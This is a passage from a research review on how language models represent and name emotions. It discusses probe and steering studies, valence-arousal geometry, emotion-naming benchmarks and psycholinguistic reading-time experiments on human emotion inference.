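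Some of this structure comes from vocabulary. When Hollowell built the vectors from Gemma's token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed the text, valence already correlated with human ratings at 0.48. The correlation for arousal started at 0.18 and reached 0.67 two thirds of the way through the model, so arousal seems to depend much more on context.

Valence and arousal are also not the whole space. In Claude, the first two components account for only about 41% of the variation between emotion vectors. In the base Gemma 2 models, the share of the first component falls from 31.6% at 2B to 26.7% at 27B, so larger models devote relatively more of the variation to other distinctions. This is what one would expect if larger models were better at naming emotions because they represent the same space in finer detail. (Google trained the 27B model differently from the smaller two, so size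 may not be the only cause.)

The boundaries between emotions are also gradual. Hollowell sorted the 171 vectors into ten families and found recognisable groups, such as anger and fear, but about a third of the assignments changed when the sorting began from a different random starting point.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that 27 emotions form a rough circle in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, like the circle that psychologists use to describe human emotions. The emotions' distances from the centre vary by about a quarter of the average in Llama and by over a third in Qwen3-14B. The valence and arousal axes fit the 27 emotions very well (r = 0.97 and 0.87 in Llama), but they were fitted to those same emotions. On 44,728 individual words, the correlations with human ratings were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The arousal correlation may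 be lower because single words have no context.

Pushing Llama's activations along these axes also changed its behaviour. On one benchmark, lowering arousal raised the share of requests it refused from 20% to 86%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to "lexical mediation": words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", lie in a different part of the plane from words like "sure", so the push directly changes how likely the model is to output each. This explains the change in refusals but not why the emotions form a circle. Because the push can change word choice directly, such experiments are not proof that a model uses valence and arousal to interpret a text.

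### Coarse distinctions are easier to read

If detecting and naming use the same space, coarse distinctions should be easier to read than fine ones in many kinds of text. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, extracted emotion directions from artificial sentences and looked for them in eight collections of human writing, from English tweets to Hindi short stories and old German plays. Directions for the same emotion had average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94, but probes using this shared space named the emotion correctly 39% to 47% of the time. The broad layout seems to carry over better than the ability to name an emotion, though high cosine similarities can also come from features common to all texts.

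*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models. In every model, the activations separated most cleanly into two clusters, which corresponded roughly to pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Agreement between clusters and the 28 detailed labels never exceeded 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at 76% to 94% of the models' depth.

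Directions for specific emotions also carry information about whether text is positive or negative. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured where tweets lay along eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. A probe using only these eight numbers could tell positive from negative tweets with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other. But removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions matched for their effect on the activations. The models evidently have other ways to classify sentiment.

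These studies all support a graded space, but their coarse distinction is between pleasant and unpleasant, while Keeman's is between emotional and neutral. A linear probe can't separate emotional from neutral using only the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant.

### What joy and grief have in common

Suppose a model represents only valence, with joy at +v, grief at −v and neutral text at zero. A linear probe gives these texts the scores w·v + b, −w·v + b and b. The first two average to b, so joy and grief can't both score higher than neutral text.

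Adding arousal doesn't let a linear probe separate all emotional text from neutral text if neutral text lies at the centre of the circle. The probe's average score over eight evenly spaced emotions equals its score at the centre, so at least one emotion must score no higher than neutral. Keeman's near-perfect detection therefore requires something that all the emotional texts share and the neutral ones lack. The toy example has an axis for this, but a space with only valence and arousal may not.

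Most of the studies above couldn't have found this shared component, because they subtract the average over all emotions before analyzing the geometry. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers better evidence. It describes the emotions as lying along a parabola, with neutral text at the bottom and positive and negative emotions on the two arms. For example, if joy is at (1, 1), grief at (−1, 1) and neutral text at (0, 0), the second coordinate separates both emotions from neutral text. The parabola may be an artifact, though, since methods that draw maps from distances can bend a simple gradient into an arch.

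Sun and colleagues found a hint of the same shape in Llama's writing. Pushing the model towards either pleasant or unpleasant emotions increased the arousal expressed in its writing. Arousal might therefore be much of what strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant texts share.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) provides similar evidence. It measured directions in Llama-3.1-8B from neutral sentences to sentences about pain or one of several emotions. The pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. Pain and joy have opposite valence, so a model that represented only valence would give them a negative similarity. The zero similarity with calm suggests that what pain shares with joy and anger is closer to arousal or intensity than to emotion in general.

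The shared component is also small. In the toy example, the directions from neutral text to two opposite emotions would have a similarity of 0.6. A probe could still use a small component if the noise along it were low, but these figures don't support an axis as dominant as the example's.

In a speech model, it seems to be larger. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that the steering directions for angry, happy and surprised speech were very similar, though a probe could still tell the three apart 68% of the time at layer 24 (chance is 33%). People often speak loudly and quickly in all three states, so the similarity may not apply to written text.

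*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) found 310 SAE features that were active on emotional texts and nearly silent on neutral ones. These could include a shared signal, but the study used only eight texts of each kind. The neutral texts were factual descriptions of topics such as scheduling and cooking, so some features may respond to storytelling.

### Perpendicular directions don't prove separate mechanisms

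With a shared axis, the one-space account looks more like Keeman's, because the model has one direction for detecting emotion and others for naming it. Keido Labs found that these directions are perpendicular but had not yet published a paper on the finding by early December 2026 ("Orthogonal Subspaces").

Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't show that there are two mechanisms. The shared axis in the toy example is exactly perpendicular to the circle of emotions, and both belong to one representation. An aircraft's altitude is likewise perpendicular to its position on the map, but a single GPS receiver calculates both.

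Directions in these models are also nearly perpendicular by default. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02 in magnitude, which puts the angle between them within about a degree of 90°. Some methods force directions to be perpendicular, as Sun and colleagues did with their valence and arousal axes. Keido Labs would need to show that the angle is surprising given how it chose the directions.

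Nearly perpendicular directions can have nearly the same effect on a model. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from stories and from images in three models that process both. Story and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31 (72° to 81° apart). Yet adding the story vectors while a model processed an image of a face changed its interpretation of the face in much the same way as adding the image vectors.

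Removing directions doesn't settle the question either. In the toy example, removing the shared axis would ruin detection but leave naming intact, and removing the plane of the circle would do the reverse. A single graded space could therefore produce a double dissociation. This flexibility is a weakness of the one-space account, which needs to make falsifiable predictions.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

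A single space would also explain why detection reaches its ceiling in early layers and naming peaks later, if each layer reduced the noise. In the toy example, detection reaches an AUROC of 0.99 once the noise falls to 1.2s, but telling neighbouring emotions apart reaches it only at 0.47s. Hollowell's results for Gemma 2 27B fit this gradual refinement. The pattern of similarities between emotions in the first 12 layers already resembles the later one (0.89, where 1 is identical), and it becomes nearly identical to it after layers 22 to 26, about halfway through the model.

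Other models don't follow this pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues found that valence is strong in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and collapses later, whereas in Apertus-8B it is absent early and emerges in the middle layers. Apertus would therefore be a good model on which to test Keeman's binary probes. If the probes detected emotion perfectly in layers before valence emerges, without relying on words that give the emotion away, an early detector would be more plausible.

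A fairer comparison of depth would use two tasks of equal difficulty. In the toy example, opposite emotions are 4s apart, as far as emotional texts are from neutral ones along the shared axis. If there is one graded space, a probe that only has to tell ecstasy from grief should reach its ceiling at about the same layer as one that detects emotion. Under the two-stage account, it should do so later. Keeman could test this with the existing activations, as long as both probes train on the same number of texts.

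The patching result is harder to explain with a single emotion space, if Keeman interprets it correctly. In a single space, copying all the activations from a rage text should move a grief vignette to the position of rage, so the model shouldn't get better at naming grief. But the definition of success is unclear, so we can't tell whether the model did get better.

Texts that vary in emotional intensity would provide another test. If a mild vignette lies half as far as an intense one from both neutral and the centre of the circle, detection in the toy example falls from 0.998 to 0.92, and the score for neighbouring emotions falls from 0.86 to 0.71. An all-or-nothing detector would instead give some mild texts a high score and others a low one, with few in between.

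Researchers could use AIPsy-Affect's 48 moderate vignettes for this. The small emotion classifier that Keeman tested gave them middling scores on average, but researchers would need the individual scores to tell whether most were middling or the average came from a mixture of high and low ones. There are only six vignettes per emotion, though, and readers would first have to confirm that they are milder. A detector in a two-stage model could also respond gradually, so this test can rule out only an all-or-nothing version.

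The most decisive test would be to apply the patch described earlier, which changes only a text's position along the detection direction, in an early layer. If this made the model better or worse at naming grief, and changes of the same size in random directions didn't, that would be good evidence for two stages. If it changed detection but not naming, a single space with several independent directions would be a better explanation.

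## Naming unnamed emotions: the answers of models and of human readers

Most people who use a language model see only its answers, which can be wrong even when a probe finds the right emotion in the model's activations. Answers are also easier than activations to compare with the answers of human readers, who often disagree about which emotion a text conveys.

### Guessing the writer's own word

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents EXPRESS, a test built from about 33,700 Reddit posts that average 259 words. The researchers masked the emotion word in phrases like "I feel sad" or "I am sad" and had 14 models supply it. The masked words cover 251 emotions. The right answer is the word the writer chose, so no annotator had to guess it.

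Texts in EXPRESS can still contain emotion words, though, so it doesn't test keyword-free text. The researchers masked only the emotion words that writers used about themselves in these phrases. In one post about getting a part in a film, the masked word is "afraid", but "scared" remains.

The strictest score counts only answers that exactly match the writer's word. The researchers also allowed for synonyms by using the NRC lexicon to turn each word into ten yes-or-no values, one for each of its eight emotions and two sentiments. An answer is a full match if all ten values agree. An F1 score gives partial credit. For example, if the writer's word is linked to anger, disgust and negative sentiment, and the model's word to anger, sadness and negative sentiment, the F1 score is 2/3. Random values would score 0.322.

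| Model | Exact word | All ten values | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 31.8% | 36.9% | 0.658 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.8% | 14.7% | 0.530 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.3% | 29.3% | 0.639 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.8% | 34.1% | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 22.2% | 0.591 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.4% | 33.8% | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% | 0.711 |
| GPT-4o, shown four similar posts with answers | 36.4% | 43.6% | 0.738 |

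The newest of these models are from 2024, so the scores don't show what current AI can do, but they do show an effect of size. Gemma's exact score more than triples between 2B and 27B, whereas in several of the probe studies, accuracy rises by only a few points between small and medium models. The tasks are very different, but larger models may gain more from using emotional information better than from having more of it.

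RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with only 125 million parameters, matches GPT-4o at naming the exact word. It was trained to fill in masked words, so the exact-word score probably measures both understanding of the emotion and knowledge of which word a Reddit user would write.

GPT-4o did no better when given about 1,000 more words of each post. Asking the models to think step by step lowered most of their scores, though for the Gemma models this was partly because they stopped answering in the right format.

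Many of the errors are near misses. The models often wrote "grateful" for "thankful", "frustrated" for "disheartened" and "anxious" for "panicked". They also chose milder words, such as "afraid" for "terrified" and "angry" for "furious". (The paper lists this last pair among the errors on the ten values, but elsewhere gives it as an example of two words with the same values.)

To find out whether such answers were wrong, Shu, Joshi and colleagues took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer disagreed on at least one of the ten values. Three experts with doctorates in psychology or related fields chose the better word without knowing which was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. They judged the two equally good for 5 and reached no majority on the other 22.

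The difference between 97 and 89 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's word was at least as good as the writer's for 102 of the 213 posts, or 48%. If these posts are typical, counting such answers as correct would raise its best score from 44% to about 71%. The experts were unanimous on only 36% of the posts, so this figure depends a lot on who judges.

### Hidden emotions

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, tested nine models in Chinese and English. The paper is from May 2026, but all the models are from 2025. Three of its tasks, with 60 items each, involve naming an emotion:

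- In apparent emotion recognition, a narrator expresses a feeling openly.
- In hidden emotion recognition, the last speaker in a dialogue conceals a feeling behind politeness or sarcasm.
- In emotion prediction, the model receives only a situation and has to work out how someone in it would feel.

The models chose from 62 emotions and had to match the experts' answer exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

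| Model | Chinese: apparent | Chinese: hidden | Chinese: prediction | English: apparent | English: hidden | English: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.94 | 57.60 | 55.56 | 60.28 | 31.94 | 55.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.32 | 57.23 | 49.72 | 59.72 | 38.33 | 50.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.95 | 48.16 | 56.67 | 57.22 | 33.33 | 51.39 |
| Grok-4 | 64.17 | 49.82 | 53.06 | 52.78 | 30.56 | 38.61 |
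| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.48 | 51.12 | 47.78 | 46.94 | 25.83 | 32.22 |

All nine models did worse on hidden than on apparent emotions in both languages. With 60 items, GPT-5's drop is only about six answers in Chinese but about 17 in English. Some items require more than one emotion, which makes an exact match harder, but the apparent emotions include about as many of these items (19) as the hidden ones (20).

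The English scores may be lower than the Chinese ones partly because of the test itself. In one English dialogue, Mary has found out that her husband secretly deletes his messages to an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that the two are chatting happily and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" The right answer is dissatisfaction and anger, but the line isn't idiomatic English and reads like a literal translation. Lv and colleagues also chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese.

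Detecting a hidden emotion is also a different problem from detecting an unnamed one, because Mary's words suggest the wrong emotion, while the urn and the untouched plate suggest the right one without naming it. The emotion prediction task is closer to Keeman's vignettes. In one item, 18-year-old Lucy comes home as her brother's classmates are laughing at a video of her, aged ten, performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. The best score on this task was 56.67% in Chinese and 55% in English. Both scores are far above the less than 2% expected from guessing, but far below the near-perfect scores of Keeman's probes.

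The wrong answers are often close to the right ones here too. In another dialogue, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered "grievance", but the experts had chosen "aversion/dissatisfaction". Lv and colleagues say the models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt.

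### Betrayed by a partner

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* tested a narrower set of situations, using 432 scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. The scenarios vary the outcome, whether the character considers it fair, and who is accountable. Models chose among anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. In the 2025 results, Gemma 7B was right 57.9% of the time, o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%.

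The models seem to have relied heavily on single cues. Gemma gave high anger ratings whenever a scenario described the outcome as unfair, whatever the outcome was. When the researchers named the emotion and asked for the outcome, the models linked both anger and disappointment to cooperating with someone who then betrays you.

The researchers take this as a failure to separate two similar emotions. But the answers scored as correct come from appraisal theory, not from human readers, and a person whose partner breaks an agreement could easily be both angry and disappointed. Without human answers to the same questions, it's hard to know how much of the remaining 42% to 48% is error.

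### Why a model can answer wrongly when a probe is right

As with the small emotion classifier that named only 5.2% of Keeman's vignettes correctly, top answers can hide information that a probe could find.

Suppose a number u in the activations is 1 when a text conveys being disheartened and 0 when it conveys mere frustration, and that the model computes these logits:

frustrated: 3 + 0.5u

disheartened: 1 + 2u

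For a disheartened text, "frustrated" gets a logit of 3.5 and "disheartened" gets 3. The model therefore answers "frustrated" for both kinds of text, although a probe that reads u would separate them perfectly. The information affects the logits, but not enough to overcome the more common word's higher starting logit.

Something like this probably happens in practice. The best models in EXPRESS used "frustrated" and "anxious" far more often than the writers did. In the SAE experiments by Shu, Singh and ElSherief, boosting the disgust features made Gemma-2-2B much better at answering "disgust".

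Another advantage of a probe is that it learns from labelled examples what the researcher means by each category. A model has to infer from the prompt that the researcher wants "loathing" and not "contempt". Examples in the prompt can help, as they did for GPT-4o.

There is some direct evidence that models represent emotions more clearly than they name them. Keeman cites a finding by Zhang and Zhong that emotions form sharper clusters inside models than the models' answers suggest. In Keeman's own experiments, probes on Llama-3-8B instruct identified the emotions in the vignettes almost perfectly, but the patching results suggest that the model itself named the emotion in only about half of the vignettes it was tested on.

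### What near misses can't tell us

Confusion between related emotions fits the two-stage account and a single graded space equally well. Under the two-stage account, a model could detect that a text is emotional and then choose the wrong one of two similar names. If emotions instead lie in a graded space, "disheartened" and "frustrated" would be close together, and a small error in position would turn one into the other. Almost any system that sorts things into categories makes most of its mistakes between similar categories.

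In these tests, the model is also told that the text expresses an emotion, so the results can't show whether it would have detected one without being told. A better test would add neutral texts and allow the answer "no emotion". Researchers could then check, among texts that human readers rate as equally intense, whether a model tends to call neutral the same texts whose emotions it misnames. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, a single quantity couldn't underlie both detecting and naming emotions, though a space with several independent directions still could.

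### What people infer while reading

Psychologists have studied a similar question in human readers since at least 1992, when Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson had people read stories that implied an emotion without naming it. The researchers timed how long people took to read the last sentence of each story, which contained an emotion word. *Assessing the automaticity of moral processing* gives the example of a woman who visits a nursing home and learns that a resident has died. If readers have already inferred that she is sad, they should read a sentence about her "sadness" faster than one about her "joy".

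*Emotion inferences during reading comprehension* (Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo, 2007) describes experiments by Gernsbacher and colleagues in which people read a sentence faster when its emotion word matched the character's implied emotion. In one experiment, the mismatching word was roughly the opposite of the right one, such as "proud" for a guilty character. In another, both words named unpleasant emotions, such as "angry" for a bored character. The delay was smaller there but still significant, so Gernsbacher and colleagues concluded that readers infer specific emotions and not just whether a character feels good or bad.

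Boredom and anger are both unpleasant, but they differ a lot in arousal. Gygax, Oakhill and Garnham (2003), in *Emotion in Text Comprehension*, therefore used the same stories with much more similar emotions. For a sad character, the last sentence might contain "sad", "depressed", "useless" or "happy". People read the sentence more slowly when it contained "happy", but equally fast with the other three words. When asked directly, they also judged several emotions to be consistent with the same story.

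The stories might have contained too little detail to single out one emotion. In *Understanding Emotions in Text* (2004), the same three researchers lengthened the stories, and in other experiments added a puzzling turn that made sense only if the reader inferred the character's emotion. People asked about the emotion now favoured the specific one the story was meant to convey, but reading times still did not differ between similar emotions.

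So people can work out a specific emotion when asked, but may not do so while just reading. The evidence that they don't is weaker, because equal reading times could also mean that the measure isn't sensitive enough to detect a small difference.

### Do slow sentences show that readers inferred an emotion?

Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo raised the more basic problem that a sentence can be quick to read just because it doesn't clash with the story. Readers who see "The weather is nice" don't infer "I take the train" in advance, but they can still fit that sentence in more easily than one that makes no sense there.

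In one experiment, 24 students read emotional stories and neutral ones. The emotional stories ended with either an emotion word or a description of the character's behaviour, and the neutral stories contained either a plausible sentence or an irrelevant one. An emotion word that didn't match the story slowed readers no more than an irrelevant sentence did in a neutral story, but mismatched behaviour slowed them significantly more.

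The researchers concluded that readers may represent a character's likely actions, such as clenching a fist or freezing, before they represent a named emotion. In *Individual differences and emotional inferences during reading comprehension*, Gillioz, Gygax and Tapiero (2012) tested 86 students on the same comparison between emotion words and behaviour, and again found a larger effect for behaviour.

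The comparison with neutral stories isn't quite fair, because the neutral sentence came second in its story while the emotional one came last. The researchers adjusted for position and length, but a sentence at the end of a story has much more context to clash with. The study had only 24 participants, so it could also have missed a modest difference between emotion words and neutral sentences. Still, this control makes the 1992 results much less convincing as evidence that people infer specific emotions as they read.

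### How the human results compare with Keeman's

The readers' general impression, which became specific on request, closely resembles Keeman's distinction between detecting an emotion and naming it. But that impression already separated sadness from happiness, so it was closer to a rough position in a graded space than to a bare sense that the story was emotional. These experiments compared different endings to emotional stories, so they didn't test whether people notice that a story is emotional before they know anything else about the emotion.

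The task matters too. Keeman's prompts, which ask for an emotion, are more like the direct questions than like ordinary reading. A closer match to the reading-time experiments would be to give a model the story without any question and measure the surprisal of each emotion word in the last sentence:

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gives to that word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. People generally take longer to read words with higher surprisal, which makes the two measures comparable.

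Researchers would have to subtract each word's surprisal after a neutral story from its surprisal after the emotional story, since "useless" may be rarer than "sad" in any context. If the difference were about equal for "sad", "depressed" and "useless" but much higher for "happy", the model would resemble Gygax and colleagues' readers.

So far, researchers have compared models and human readers on these stories by asking direct questions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning*, gave the 1992 stories to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Chinese high-school students, who read them in English. Each had to complete a sentence such as "At that moment, John felt…". The researchers analysed 82 sets of answers from the students and from each model.

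For the story about anger, GPT-4 answered "betrayed" in all 82 runs, while 41 students answered "angry". For the story about shyness, GPT-4's most common answer was "nervous". These models are now very old, and 82 runs of one model aren't equivalent to 82 readers. But answering "betrayed" hardly shows a failure to understand why someone would be angry. As in EXPRESS, a test that accepts only one word can count a reasonable answer as a mistake.

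### A fast route to emotion in the brain?

Keeman's term "affect reception" is based on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's theory of a fast and a slow route. In Keeman's summary, the fast route runs directly from the thalamus to the amygdala, takes about 12 milliseconds and registers roughly how pleasant and how arousing something is. The slow route runs through the cortex, takes about 40 milliseconds and identifies the emotion.

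Much of the evidence for the fast route comes from rats that learned to fear a sound. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion Processing and the Amygdala*, reviewed the anatomy and physiology of vision and argued that a route bypassing the cortex probably isn't prominent when people process emotional images. They proposed that the cortex plays a much larger part, with many routes operating at once.

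Some experiments also suggest that people recognise what they see before they evaluate it. Nummenmaa, Hyönä and Calvo (2010), in *Semantic Categorization Precedes Affective Evaluation of Visual Scenes*, briefly showed people pairs of pictures. In one task, they had to look towards the picture with an animal, and in another towards the pleasant or unpleasant one. People could do both in under 220 milliseconds, but they were always faster with animals. The researchers concluded that emotional evaluation depends on recognising the scene first. However, animals may just be easier to spot, and comparisons between detecting and naming emotions in models have the same problem.

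The fast route is an even less natural comparison for written text. The shape of the word "urn" is not alarming, so a reader has to recognise the word before it can have any emotional effect, and recognition requires the cortex.

The architecture also differs, because LeDoux's two routes run in parallel and the slow one doesn't need the output of the fast one, whereas in a strict two-stage account naming needs the output of detection. A transformer could work either way, since later layers can read both the original information in the residual stream and whatever earlier layers have added to it. Only experiments on the model can show which way it works.

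The analogy with the brain is still a reasonable source of hypotheses, but it could count against early detection. If people have to recognise a scene before they can evaluate it, a model that works like the brain should represent the urn and the empty seat before it represents emotion. Shu, Singh and ElSherief reported an order closer to this, with features for concepts appearing before features for emotion.
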